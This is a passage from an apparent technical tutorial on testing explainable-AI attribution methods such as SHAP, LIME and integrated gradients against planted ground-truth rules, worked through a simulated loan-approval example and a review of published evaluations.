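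Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional answer a mistake. They distinguish the applicant's real amount from the number that goes into the model. The two fields always match in the real world, but anyone with access to the model can change one input and leave the other alone. They argue that an explanation of the model should describe how such a change affects the output, as the marginal version does. The marginal version assumes only that the inputs cause the output, and requires no assumptions about how the applicants' characteristics affect one another. They therefore advise against trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately.

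Their argument also explains how K can receive credit even though it contributes nothing to the model. Shapley's theory guarantees zero credit only to a player that adds nothing to the function v, the expected output for each set of revealed features. Under the conditional version, revealing K raises v, so the guarantee does not apply to K.

The objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. To get the 1/2 in the third row, it has to include applications whose two amount fields differ. This is harmless when the model ignores K, but not when the model computes 11H − 10K. That model returns the same output as the simpler one for every real application, because H and K are always equal, yet the marginal version gives H a score of 5.5 and K a score of −5. The conditional version gives H and K 1/4 each for both models. Sarpong and Commey report that Kjersti Aas,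 Martin Jullum and Anders Løland reject the marginal version in risk management because it can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

The disagreement is about whether two models that behave identically on every real case should have the same explanation. If they should, the conditional version is right, because it depends only on the model's outputs for real cases. The marginal version is right if the explanation should show which features a model uses.

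Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general, and their experiments on loans and gene activity favoured different ones. They point out that the conditional version can be useful even when the question is about a model. If a lender removes a sensitive characteristic from the inputs, the model may still depend on it through correlated features. Conditional values can reveal this dependence by giving the removed characteristic credit, although Chen and colleagues concede that simpler checks of correlation can reveal it too.

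Credit shifts gradually between features as their correlation increases. One of their simulated models is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. If all three features equal 1 and are independent, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are instead normally distributed with correlation ρ, their conditional values become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

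In the loan data, this affects the phone call (E), which agrees with D in 90% of cases. Suppose the model follows the planted rule and ignores the call, but the explainer receives all three features. For a refused application, the expected values are:

| Version | H | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, with or without a call | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Conditional, after a call | 0.408 | 0.208 | 0.133 |
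| Conditional, without a call | 0.342 | 0.542 | −0.133 |

Each row adds up to 0.75, apart from rounding. Missing documents are expected after a call, so the conditional version assigns some of their credit to the call. Without a call, they are unexpected, and their score is more than twice as high. The conditional version also changes the score of the amount, even though the amount is independent of both the call and the missing documents.

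The marginal row is the natural reference for testing whether an explanation matches what the model does. A tester can calculate the conditional row exactly from the planted distribution, but the method under test has to estimate it from a sample. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the conditional expectations involved as non-trivial to estimate, so a mismatch may come from estimation error rather than from the method computing the wrong quantity.

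To keep both kinds of information, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value in a way that combines the two versions. For the copied amount field, this kind of split would attribute the 1/4 that K receives to its correlation with H, not to the model.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can also receive credit when it has no statistical relationship with the label. Suppose someone wants to work out the weight of a parcel's contents from the total weight and the weight of the box. The weight of the box is unrelated to the weight of the contents, but subtracting it from the total gives the exact answer. The box's weight is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

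Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work through a simple case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The label z is either −1 or 1, and the two features are x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to z. A model that uses only x₂ does no better than chance, and one that uses only x₁ makes mistakes when the disturbance is large. The best model computes x₁ − x₂ = z + d − d = z, which is always right.

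This model is linear and both features have mean zero, so the marginal SHAP values are x₁ and −x₂. If the disturbance is also −1 or 1 with equal probability, the values for a positive label are:

| d | x₁ | x₂ | Marginal values for x₁, x₂ | Conditional values for x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the second row, the marginal version gives all the credit to the feature that is unrelated to the label and none to the feature that contains the label. The conditional version splits the credit, because x₁ = 0 is equally likely with either label and x₂ is needed to tell which is correct. For a negative label, the values are the same with the signs reversed.

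Wilming and colleagues also derive the result for normally distributed noise in both features, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best weights are then in the ratio 1 to −c s₁/s₂, so the suppressor has a non-zero weight whenever the noise is correlated. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative feature's in absolute value, so looking only at the top-ranked feature doesn't solve the problem.

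LIME, permutation importance, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also credit the suppressor. Some methods that use the statistics of the training data give it zero credit. One of them scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example, the output is z, which has zero covariance with x₂.

Whether crediting x₂ is an error depends on the standard the tester uses. The credit is faithful to the model, which uses x₂ and would be less accurate without it. Wilming and colleagues use a different criterion, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They call this definition tentative, and it can't serve as a general standard. When the planted rule is XOR, each of the two conditions is independent of the label on its own, so the criterion would rule out both features.

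The criterion does identify a real risk for users. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, which alters the model's output without affecting the real outcome. Similarly, using a lighter box changes an estimate of the contents' weight based on the old total weight, but not the contents themselves. It is unclear how often explanations make such recommendations. In the simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), SHAP, LIME and several other methods assigned importance to suppressors, but the paper notes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary greatly between applications.

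A tester can accidentally create a suppressor by adding measurement noise to one feature and recording the same noise in a second feature meant to be a distractor. A method that correctly gives the second feature credit would then seem to fail the test.

### The logical objection

Some researchers reject Shapley values as a measure of importance even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare them with a definition of relevance from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set.

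For a refused loan, the only abductive explanation is H and D together. For a low amount with missing documents, the amount alone guarantees a grant, so D is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is still +1/8. Huang and Marques-Silva describe this fault, in which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score. They also found predictions in which a relevant feature scores zero and others in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

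In one of their examples, x₁ is a switch. The output equals x₂ if x₁ is true and x₃ if x₁ is false. When all three are true, the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. The switch is therefore relevant, but its Shapley value is zero. Revealing it after only x₂ raises the expected output by 1/4, revealing it after only x₃ lowers it by 1/4, and revealing it first or last has no effect.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with two features that are each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ is 1 and −1/2 when x₂ is 0. When both features are 1, x₁ alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0, while x₂ gets 1/4. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output from its average of 3/4 to 1, and revealing x₁ after x₂ lowers it from 5/4 to 1. The Shapley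 value of x₁ averages these two changes, which cancel.

The problem also occurs in published models, not just in examples built to show it. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva checked every possible input to two decision trees from earlier publications. An irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs to a medical tree (19.7%) and 82 of 486 inputs to a tree that classifies ripeness (16.8%). In five other models, the rate among tested inputs ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misordering can occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

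The critics support their definition by considering which changes would reverse a decision. A set of changes that reverses it, with no unnecessary changes, never includes an irrelevant feature. For an applicant with a low amount and missing documents, changing the amount alone is enough to turn the grant into a refusal, while changing the documents alone is not.

Their alternative keeps Shapley's formula but replaces v. The new v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For a refused loan, only H and D together have the value 1, so each gets 1/2. For a low amount with missing documents, H gets 1 and D gets 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same approach and presents a corrected use of Shapley values as the solution. The critics therefore object to using expected outputs, not to Shapley's way of dividing credit.

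Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the new scores, on 11 datasets. They measured how closely the two tools agreed on the top-ranked features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of irises. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools is overstated, given the result for irises. The two scores often differ, but this comparison can't show which is better because it has no independent standard of importance.

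One reply is that the two scores measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this objection, saying that they cannot see what meaning such a score could have without misleading people. The loan example suggests one. Missing documents raise the probability of refusal from 1/4 to 1/2 for someone who does not yet know the amount, and the +1/8 is half of that rise. The score describes how the evidence moved the expected output, whereas relevance is about what settled the decision. Their claim that users will misread the score is more convincing. Someone who sees positive credit for missing documents may well conclude that the missing documents counted against the applicant in this decision.

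The two sides also use "irrelevant" differently. Chen and colleagues apply the word to features that a model never uses, which marginal SHAP always gives zero attribution. The critics also apply it to features that the model uses in other cases but that make no difference to the prediction being explained when the other features are held fixed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a zero for any feature with "no influence" on the prediction but didn't define influence, so both readings are possible.

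One drawback of logical relevance is that it is all or nothing, so a set of features that makes refusal 99.9% certain counts for no more than an empty set. It also considers every combination of values, including impossible ones such as two amount fields that disagree, and critics of marginal SHAP make the same complaint about that method. It can also be very hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) argues that other measures derived from the Shapley value could avoid the faults, but that no measure that respects relevance can be computed efficiently in general, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of models. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on an untested input.

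Other replies limit the objection's scope without answering it. In *SHAining on Process Mining*, Maldonado, Frey and colleagues (2025) note that the objection concerns explanations of single predictions. They use Shapley values to study how characteristics of event logs affect the performance of process-mining algorithms, which they regard as a different problem. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends using imperfect methods against "explainability perfectionism", though it isn't a reply to Huang and Marques-Silva.

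The practical solution for a planted-rule test is to work out both the values the method is defined to compute and which features settled the decision. A method for computing SHAP values is correct to return +1/8 for missing documents in a granted case, but that result is a reason to choose another method if users need to know which features settled the decision.

### How much one explanation reveals about a model

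An attribution can have the expected value and still give its recipient little information about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, propose a way to measure this. They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible, keep those that give the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well the models in the set can fit random labels.

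The loan model is an ideal case, in which a single exact explanation can identify the entire rule. Suppose the recipient knows that the model uses only H and D and outputs 0 or 1, and sees that it refuses an application with a high amount and missing documents. The other three combinations of H and D could each produce either output, so eight rules are still possible. Each rule gives a different pair of Shapley values for this application, and only AND gives 3/8 for both H and D.

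This quickly stops being typical as models get larger. With ten yes-or-no features, one prediction leaves 1,023 other outputs unknown, and the explanation has only ten numbers. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradient-based explanations are also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its slope and curvature are known to be small.

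The recipient's prior knowledge therefore matters as much as the model itself. A tester who knows that the planted rule is simple can infer much more from two numbers than an applicant who receives the same numbers from a real bank without knowing what kind of model it uses.

Günther and colleagues suggest that the developer either disclose that the model is simple or robust, or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the case instead of a single point. For the loan model, publishing the attributions for all four combinations of amount and documents would be enough.

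## Checking that the model learned the rule

The expected attributions in the previous section assume that the model reproduces the planted rule exactly, so the tester has to check whether it does.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

The model described earlier that uses the amount (H) and phone calls (E) is 95% accurate, although it does not use whether documents are missing (D). Training is unlikely to produce this model if D is available in every case, because H and D together predict the label perfectly. Training is more likely to produce it if D is often unrecorded, or if the training data contain few high-amount applications in which E and D differ.

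Suppose this model refuses an application with a high amount (H), missing documents (D) and a call (E). The correct marginal SHAP values are 3/8 for H, 3/8 for E and 0 for D. A tester who compares them with the planted rule would count the credit for E and the zero for D as errors, although both correctly describe the model. Conditional SHAP gives D 0.133 because missing documents make a call likely, so its values look closer to the rule.

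Even a model with perfect accuracy can rely partly on the call. Suppose a model gives every low amount a refusal probability of 0. For a high amount, it starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 if documents are missing and adds 0.3 if there was a call. The output for a high amount is then 0.6 or 0.9 if documents are missing, and 0.1 or 0.4 if they are not. If the bank refuses above 0.5, every decision matches the planted rule. But for a refused application with a call, the correct marginal SHAP values are about 0.35 for the high amount (H), 0.19 for the missing documents (D) and 0.11 for the call (E), so an explanation that gives the call no credit would be wrong about this model.

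### Four possible outcomes

What a result says about the explanation method depends on whether the model learned the rule.

| Model learned the rule? | Explanation matches the rule? | What follows about the explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | It was right about this model. |
| yes | no | It made an error, provided that the expected answer and the baseline are correct. |
| no | yes | It was wrong about the model, although a recovery score counts this as a success. |
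| no | no | Nothing follows until the tester compares the explanation with what the model does. |

For example, if the model relies on calls, an explanation that names H and E is right and one that names H and the channel (C) is wrong, but neither matches the rule. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* uses the term "blame problem" for the uncertainty over whether a poor score is the fault of the explanation or the model. The paper finds this problem in every type of evaluation it reviews except comparisons with models that people can read directly.

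A match between the explanation and the rule can also mislead. A method that ignored the model and ranked features by their correlation with the labels would pick H and D every time, so it would pass any test in which the model had learned the rule. The tester can catch such a method by applying it to a model known to ignore D.

### Checks on a trained model

The simplest check is to calculate accuracy separately for each combination of H and D. The table shows the results for six models that training might produce. The last column covers both combinations in which the amount is low.

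| Model refuses when | Overall accuracy | High amount, documents missing | High amount, documents complete | Low amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| H and E | 95% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| H and (D or E) | 97.5% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| H and D and E | 97.5% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| H | 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| never | 75% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last two models have the same overall accuracy but make opposite mistakes. The breakdown also distinguishes a wrong rule from noisy labels. If the tester flips 5% of the labels at random, the planted rule scores 95% for every combination. The model that uses H and E scores 95% for low amounts but only 86% for high ones.

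Accuracy depends only on the final decision, so it can't detect a model whose probabilities shift by 0.3 after a call. To detect it, the tester needs pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. Under the planted rule, changing D should reverse the decision whenever the amount is high and never when it is low. Changing H should reverse it only when documents are missing, and changing E should have no effect. The tester should compare the model's numerical outputs as well as its decisions, and choose beforehand how large a difference to tolerate.

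These pairs have to cover every combination of values of the other features. The model that refuses when H and (D or E) hold responds to D only if the amount is high and there was no call. A tester who tried only applications with a call would conclude that the documents don't affect the model's decision.

The tester must also hold the call (E) fixed when changing the documents (D). If the tester changes D and lets the data generator draw a new value for E, the resulting application will be realistic, but E will usually change too, and the model that uses H and E will respond to that. For high amounts with missing documents, its average output would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, which makes it look as if the model reads D. Holding E fixed does not create impossible inputs in the loan data, because the call and the documents disagree in 10% of cases.

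When there are too many features to try every pair, the tester can generate a new test set in which the stand-in no longer tracks the planted feature. The accuracy of the model that uses H and E falls from 95% to 75% if E agrees with D only half the time, and to 55% if they agree in only 10% of cases. The planted rule's accuracy stays at 100% in both cases. This check works only for stand-ins that the tester knows about.

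The tester should repeat these checks on models trained with several random seeds. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which the output depended on some features being zero. The mean squared error of the trained networks averaged 1.1 over five initialisations, with a standard deviation of 2.0, so at least one network must have been much worse than the others.

Researchers can keep the models that fail. If one seed produces a model that relies on D and another produces one that relies on E, a faithful method should explain them differently. Averaging the scores over all seeds would hide this, because it would penalise the method for correctly describing the second model.

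### Models with known behaviour

With three yes-or-no inputs, the paired check gives the model's output for all eight combinations. The tester can use these outputs to calculate the model's own Shapley values without assuming that the model learned the rule. Suppose the model outputs 0.95 for applications that the rule refuses and 0.05 for the rest. For a refusal, the correct values for H and D are then 0.9 × 3/8, or about 0.34 each. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, which is still manageable, but the approach soon becomes impractical with more inputs and does not work for continuous ones.

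Another solution is to skip training and use the rule itself as the model. KernelSHAP and LIME can explain it because they need only its outputs. Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generated synthetic classifiers of this type, whose reasons for each decision are known by design. He did this because researchers often check only whether an explanation leads to the same decision as the model, and an explanation can do so while giving a different reason. In most of the bank's cases, for instance, an explanation based on calls leads to the same decision as one based on documents.

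*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) tests explanation methods on several benchmarks. The SENECA benchmarks supply the predictive function, so the researchers could apply the methods to it directly. Another group of datasets, each with 1,000 cases and four features, has no such function. For these, the researchers trained ensembles of decision trees to imitate the process that generated the labels, then applied the methods to the trees. A low score on these datasets could mean that the trees learned the process badly or that the explanation method failed.

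Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that rule-based classifiers can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs. Many methods also need access to a neural network's internals, usually its gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input.

### Handcrafted networks

A tester can meet this objection by setting a network's weights by hand. For the bank's rule, a single unit that computes max(0, H + D − 1) is enough, because it outputs 1 when H and D are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues built XAI-Units, a software package that pairs handcrafted networks with synthetic datasets. Each pair tests one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one small part of a program. The behaviours include weighted sums, features that cancel each other out, features whose weight depends on another feature, and AND and OR rules. For comparison, the package also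 provides networks trained on the same data.

One of the handcrafted networks exposed an error in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods. Some of the network's inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they do not affect the predicted probabilities and should get no attribution. With Captum's default settings, DeepLIFT gave these inputs a mean squared attribution of 62.9. When Lee and colleagues explained the class scores instead of the probabilities and applied the normalisation recommended in the original DeepLIFT paper, the figure fell to zero. On the trained network, the default settings produced an error of only 0.002, so a test on the trained network alone would probably have missed the problem.

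Known networks also make it easier to compare explanation methods that estimate the same quantity. On a handcrafted AND network with ten inputs, KernelSHAP's mean squared error was 0.355, compared with 0.010 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. Both methods explained the same network, which followed its rule perfectly, so the difference must come from the methods or their settings. The errors themselves are harder to interpret because both methods estimate Shapley values, while the reference answer divides the credit equally among the inputs that would have to change to reverse the output. For a low amount with missing documents, the reference answer gives all the credit to the amount, whereas the exact Shapley value for the documents is +1/8.

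The methods generally did worse on trained networks than on handcrafted ones, even when the trained networks' predictions were almost perfect. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, had no error on the handcrafted AND network. Its error on the trained networks was 0.044, although their mean squared prediction error was only about 0.001. One likely reason is that the line passes through values between "true" and "false", which are absent from the training data, so training does not constrain the network to match the handcrafted one there. Checks that use only valid inputs would not reveal this difference.

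An explanation method's scores on a handcrafted network can depend on which formula the network uses for the rule. The formula 2 × max(0, H + D − 1.5) also reproduces the bank's rule exactly, but its gradients for a refused application are twice those of max(0, H + D − 1). A method that multiplies each input by its gradient therefore gives H and D scores of 2 instead of 1, while their SHAP values stay the same. Lee and colleagues found a more serious problem with features that cancel each other out. In their handcrafted network, the cancellation reduced the gradients to zero, so gradient-based methods gave neither feature any credit. DeepLIFT's error was 0.175 on this network but 0.061 on the trained one, perhaps because training had spread the cancellation over several units. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones.

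### Transparent models

A transparent model is a compromise, since it learns from data but people can see how it uses each feature. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an explainable boosting machine to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. This type of model learns a separate curve for each feature, plus some interactions between pairs of features, and adds them up. The data contain no planted rule, but the model's structure shows how important each feature is to its predictions.

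Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared this known ranking with rankings from post-hoc methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of features in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. KernelSHAP scored 0.724 with 25 explanation samples (about 86% of pairs ordered correctly) and 0.870 with 500 (about 93%). LIME levelled off at about 0.63 (81%) as the number of samples increased. Only about six of LIME's top ten features were among the model's actual top ten.

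KernelSHAP and LIME explained the transparent model itself, so these gaps cannot come from a model that learned something unexpected. But in another comparison in the same audit, a version of SHAP for decision trees explained a different model, XGBoost. Even with 10,000 samples, the agreement between that SHAP ranking and the transparent model's ranking was 0.884. Some or all of the disagreement could reflect real differences between the two models.

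The gaps for KernelSHAP and LIME may not be purely estimation errors. LIME measures how a model behaves around each case rather than a feature's importance across the whole population, so its ranking might differ even without errors. The number of samples also appears to be the number of respondents explained. If so, KernelSHAP's improvement may come from averaging over more people rather than from better individual explanations.

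### Measuring each feature's effect

A tester who can't read the model can change its input instead. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of part of an input as f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model, x is the original input and x′ is the input with that part removed or altered. When the model that uses H and E refuses after a call and with documents missing, this gives 1 for H, 1 for E and 0 for D, which correctly shows that the model ignores the documents.

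These numbers measure something different from SHAP values, however. For a refusal under the planted rule, H and D each have an effect of 1, but their SHAP values are 3/8. For a low amount with complete documents, changing either feature alone leaves the decision unchanged, so both effects are zero, but the correct SHAP values are −1/8 each. A tester who used the interventions as the reference would mark these correct SHAP values as errors.

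There is also some disagreement about whether a model's response to altered inputs can be trusted. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* gives the example of a photograph of an indigo bunting. LIME may correctly highlight the bird's body, but if the classifier still predicts a bird with the body blanked out, LIME appears to be wrong. The paper attributes this to the classifier, which may make confident mistakes on such strange images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think explanations should describe what the model does, including its mistakes, but they agree that removing parts of natural data can create unrealistic inputs. They therefore use synthetic data from which parts can be removed cleanly. The loan data avoid the problem too, since every combination of H, D and E occurs.

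### Does an accurate model have to use the planted signal?

Many tests skip these checks and rely on accuracy. Baer describes the usual assumption that a highly accurate model probably uses the planted feature if nothing else distinguishes the classes. A model does need some information about the label to predict better than chance, but it is hard to be sure that the planted feature is the only source of that information, and a model may need only part of the feature.

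Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) designed the dataset in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* so that only the shape drawn on each image would indicate its class. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images used backgrounds that were not in the training images. The models were about 99% accurate, compared with 17% for guessing. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the models used the shapes and not the backgrounds, which is reasonable given this design.

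The reference answer marks the whole shape as important, but the models may not have used all of it. A model might recognise a triangle from one corner, and an explanation that highlighted only that corner would then be faithful but score lower. The edge between the shape and the background may also matter. XAI-Units allows for this in its own image tests by counting a margin around each shape, three pixels wide by default, as correct.

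In those image tests, Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on shapes against textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, the networks were 86% accurate on average, and about 95% of the attribution fell on the shape. When some shapes appeared more often on particular backgrounds, so that the background carried information about the shape, average accuracy was 93%, but only about half of the attribution fell on the shape. The networks were probably using the background to improve their predictions, so choosing the most accurate model would have meant choosing one that relied less on the planted signal.

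For vision transformers, another type of image classifier, only about 70% of the attribution fell on the shape, even with balanced backgrounds. Lee and colleagues suggest that these models attend more freely to distant parts of an image, but the explanation methods could also work less well on them. The models were trained rather than handcrafted, so the test can't show which reason is right.

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber and colleagues, 2021) raises further objections about tests on graph neural networks, which make predictions from data about nodes and the links between them. Testers often plant a small pattern of linked nodes, called a motif, and expect the explanation to highlight it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the problems Faber and colleagues found with such tests.

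A model can treat one class as its default. If one class contains motif A and the other contains motif B, the model can look only for B and assign everything else to the first class. It is then perfectly accurate without using A, so an explanation that highlights A is wrong. The same could happen in Baer's example, in which one class of time series contains a pulse and the other an oscillation. A model that detects only the oscillation would classify every series correctly, but the reference answer would still require an explanation to highlight the pulse.

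Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. If part of a motif is enough for a correct prediction, the tester should not expect an explanation to include all of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found this redundancy in a common benchmark whose motif is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The whole house, the square alone and the triangle alone each led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases.

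Faber and colleagues also warn that a trivial method can succeed by accident, for example by highlighting the nodes nearest to the one being classified. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that in some benchmarks, randomly chosen nodes or links can recover the planted answer. If a network performs poorly, or its architecture makes it process parts of the graph outside the motif, an explanation may miss the motif because the network did not rely on it alone.

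Despite the title of their paper, Faber and colleagues recommend synthetic data with known answers, and they offer three datasets designed to avoid these problems. The bank's rule avoids redundant evidence for refusals, because a refusal requires both a high amount and missing documents. Grants can still have redundant evidence, because when the amount is low and the documents are complete, either fact alone guarantees the outcome.

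*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes searching for the smallest motif that predicts the class well and using it as the reference answer. This would replace the house with something simpler. But when the square and the triangle predict the class about equally well, a network could have learned either or both, and it doesn't necessarily use the smaller one. The tester would still have to remove each part in turn, and then both together, to see how that network responds.

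## Scoring explanations, and what published tests found

After working out the expected answer and checking the model, the tester decides how closely an explanation matches that answer. Some testers judge this from a plot. Others calculate a score, and the choice of score can change which method comes out best.

### Judging a plot by eye

Park, Küsters and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Predictive Decision Mining for Operational Support*, simulated a purchasing process with a planted rule that customs hold any order from outside the EU with a base price above €50 per item. They trained a neural network to predict which orders customs would hold, then plotted its SHAP values.

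The first plot showed that non-EU origin strongly raised the predicted probability of a hold. It also showed effects from product categories, which are not in the rule. Electronics, which have high base prices, raised the probability, and "Odds and Ends", which have low ones, lowered it, so the categories stood in for price. Park and colleagues then excluded product names, categories and vendors. The four features with the most impact were now EU origin, non-EU origin, the total price and the number of items. They concluded that the explanation was reliable.

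This conclusion is too generous. Park and colleagues knew which features to exclude because they had written the rule, but an analyst with a real event log would not know. The first plot may also have been more faithful, since a network can predict holds quite well from product categories. If they retrained the network without the categories, the second plot describes a different model.

A tester could make the same comparison stricter by writing down the expected result first. The price per item is the total price divided by the number of items, so a higher total should push towards a hold and more items should push away from one. A plot that ranked the right features highest but showed the wrong direction for the number of items would then fail. The plots cannot show the €50 threshold as a condition, or that both conditions are necessary. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP values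 express less than a logical rule does.

### What each score measures

The most common scores are based on the *k* features with the largest absolute attributions. Precision is the share of these *k* features that the rule uses, and recall is the share of the rule's features that appear among them. The two are equal if *k* is the number of features in the rule. Even a perfect explanation can't reach full precision if *k* is larger than that, or full recall if *k* is smaller.

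*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes scores that Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues introduced to compare two explanation methods. Agarwal and colleagues use them to compare an explanation with a known answer. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that the two explanations have in common. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its attribution has the same sign in both, and rank agreement only if it has the same position in both. Rank correlation compares the order of all the features and runs from −1 to 1.

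Other scores compare how the credit is distributed. The tester takes the absolute value of each feature's credit and divides it by the total of these values to get the feature's share. If *e* is a feature's share in the explanation and *g* its share in the correct answer, the similarity score (SIM) adds up the smaller of *e* and *g* over all features. It is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) adds up *g* × log(*g*/*e*), and lower values are better.

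Case 5 in the loan data shows how these scores can disagree. The amount was high (H), the documents were complete (D = 0), there was a call (E) anyway, the channel (C) was online, and the bank granted the loan. If the model follows the planted rule, the correct marginal SHAP values are 0.125 for H, −0.375 for D and zero for C and E. The table scores four invented explanations against these values, using the top two features and natural logarithms.

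| Explanation | H | D | C | E | Top-2 precision | Sign agreement | Rank correlation | SIM | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs dropped | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Call credited | 0.025 | −0.375 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Credit spread | 0.050 | −0.375 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Documents only | 0 | −0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.75 | infinite |

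The explanation with its signs dropped gets a perfect result on every score except sign agreement, although it implies that complete documents counted towards refusal. The explanation that credits the call and the one that spreads a little credit everywhere have nearly the same SIM, but their precision differs. For the last explanation, precision depends on how the software breaks a three-way tie for second place.

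KL is infinite for that explanation because it gives H no credit. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant to each share, but the result then depends on the constant. With 10⁻¹⁰ the KL is about 5.2, and with 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the value used in a benchmark of eye-movement prediction, it is about 8.4. Yet "documents only" correctly identifies the feature that settled the decision, because complete documents guarantee a grant. A poor score may therefore mean only that the method and the reference measure different things.

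SIM and KL are popular in research that predicts where people look in photographs. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) tested them by removing a quarter of the important pixels from a perfect prediction. SIM fell from 1 to 0.78, still well above the 0.33 for a uniform prediction. KL rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for the uniform prediction. KL is therefore a poor choice for scoring methods that select only a few features by design.

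Rank correlation can be misleading when the correct attribution for some features is zero. Suppose a model has 20 features and uses only five. An explanation that ranks those five in reverse order but gives the other 15 exactly zero has a rank correlation of 0.95. An explanation that ranks the five correctly but gives each of the others a slightly different, negligible amount scores only about 0.76 on average. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids the inflation from matching zeros by comparing only features with non-zero scores. This hides credit given to irrelevant features, so the tester should separately report the share of credit those features receive.

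### Telling AND from OR

None of these scores shows whether an explanation has recovered the form of the rule, because a list of single-feature attributions may not contain that information. For example, if the baseline is an application with a low amount and complete documents, then for an application where both conditions hold, H and D each get a Shapley value of 1/2 under either AND or OR. The values in the earlier table differed only because that table used the whole population as the baseline.

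The missing information is in the interaction between the features, meaning the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

I(H, D) = v(H, D) − v(H) − v(D) + v(∅)

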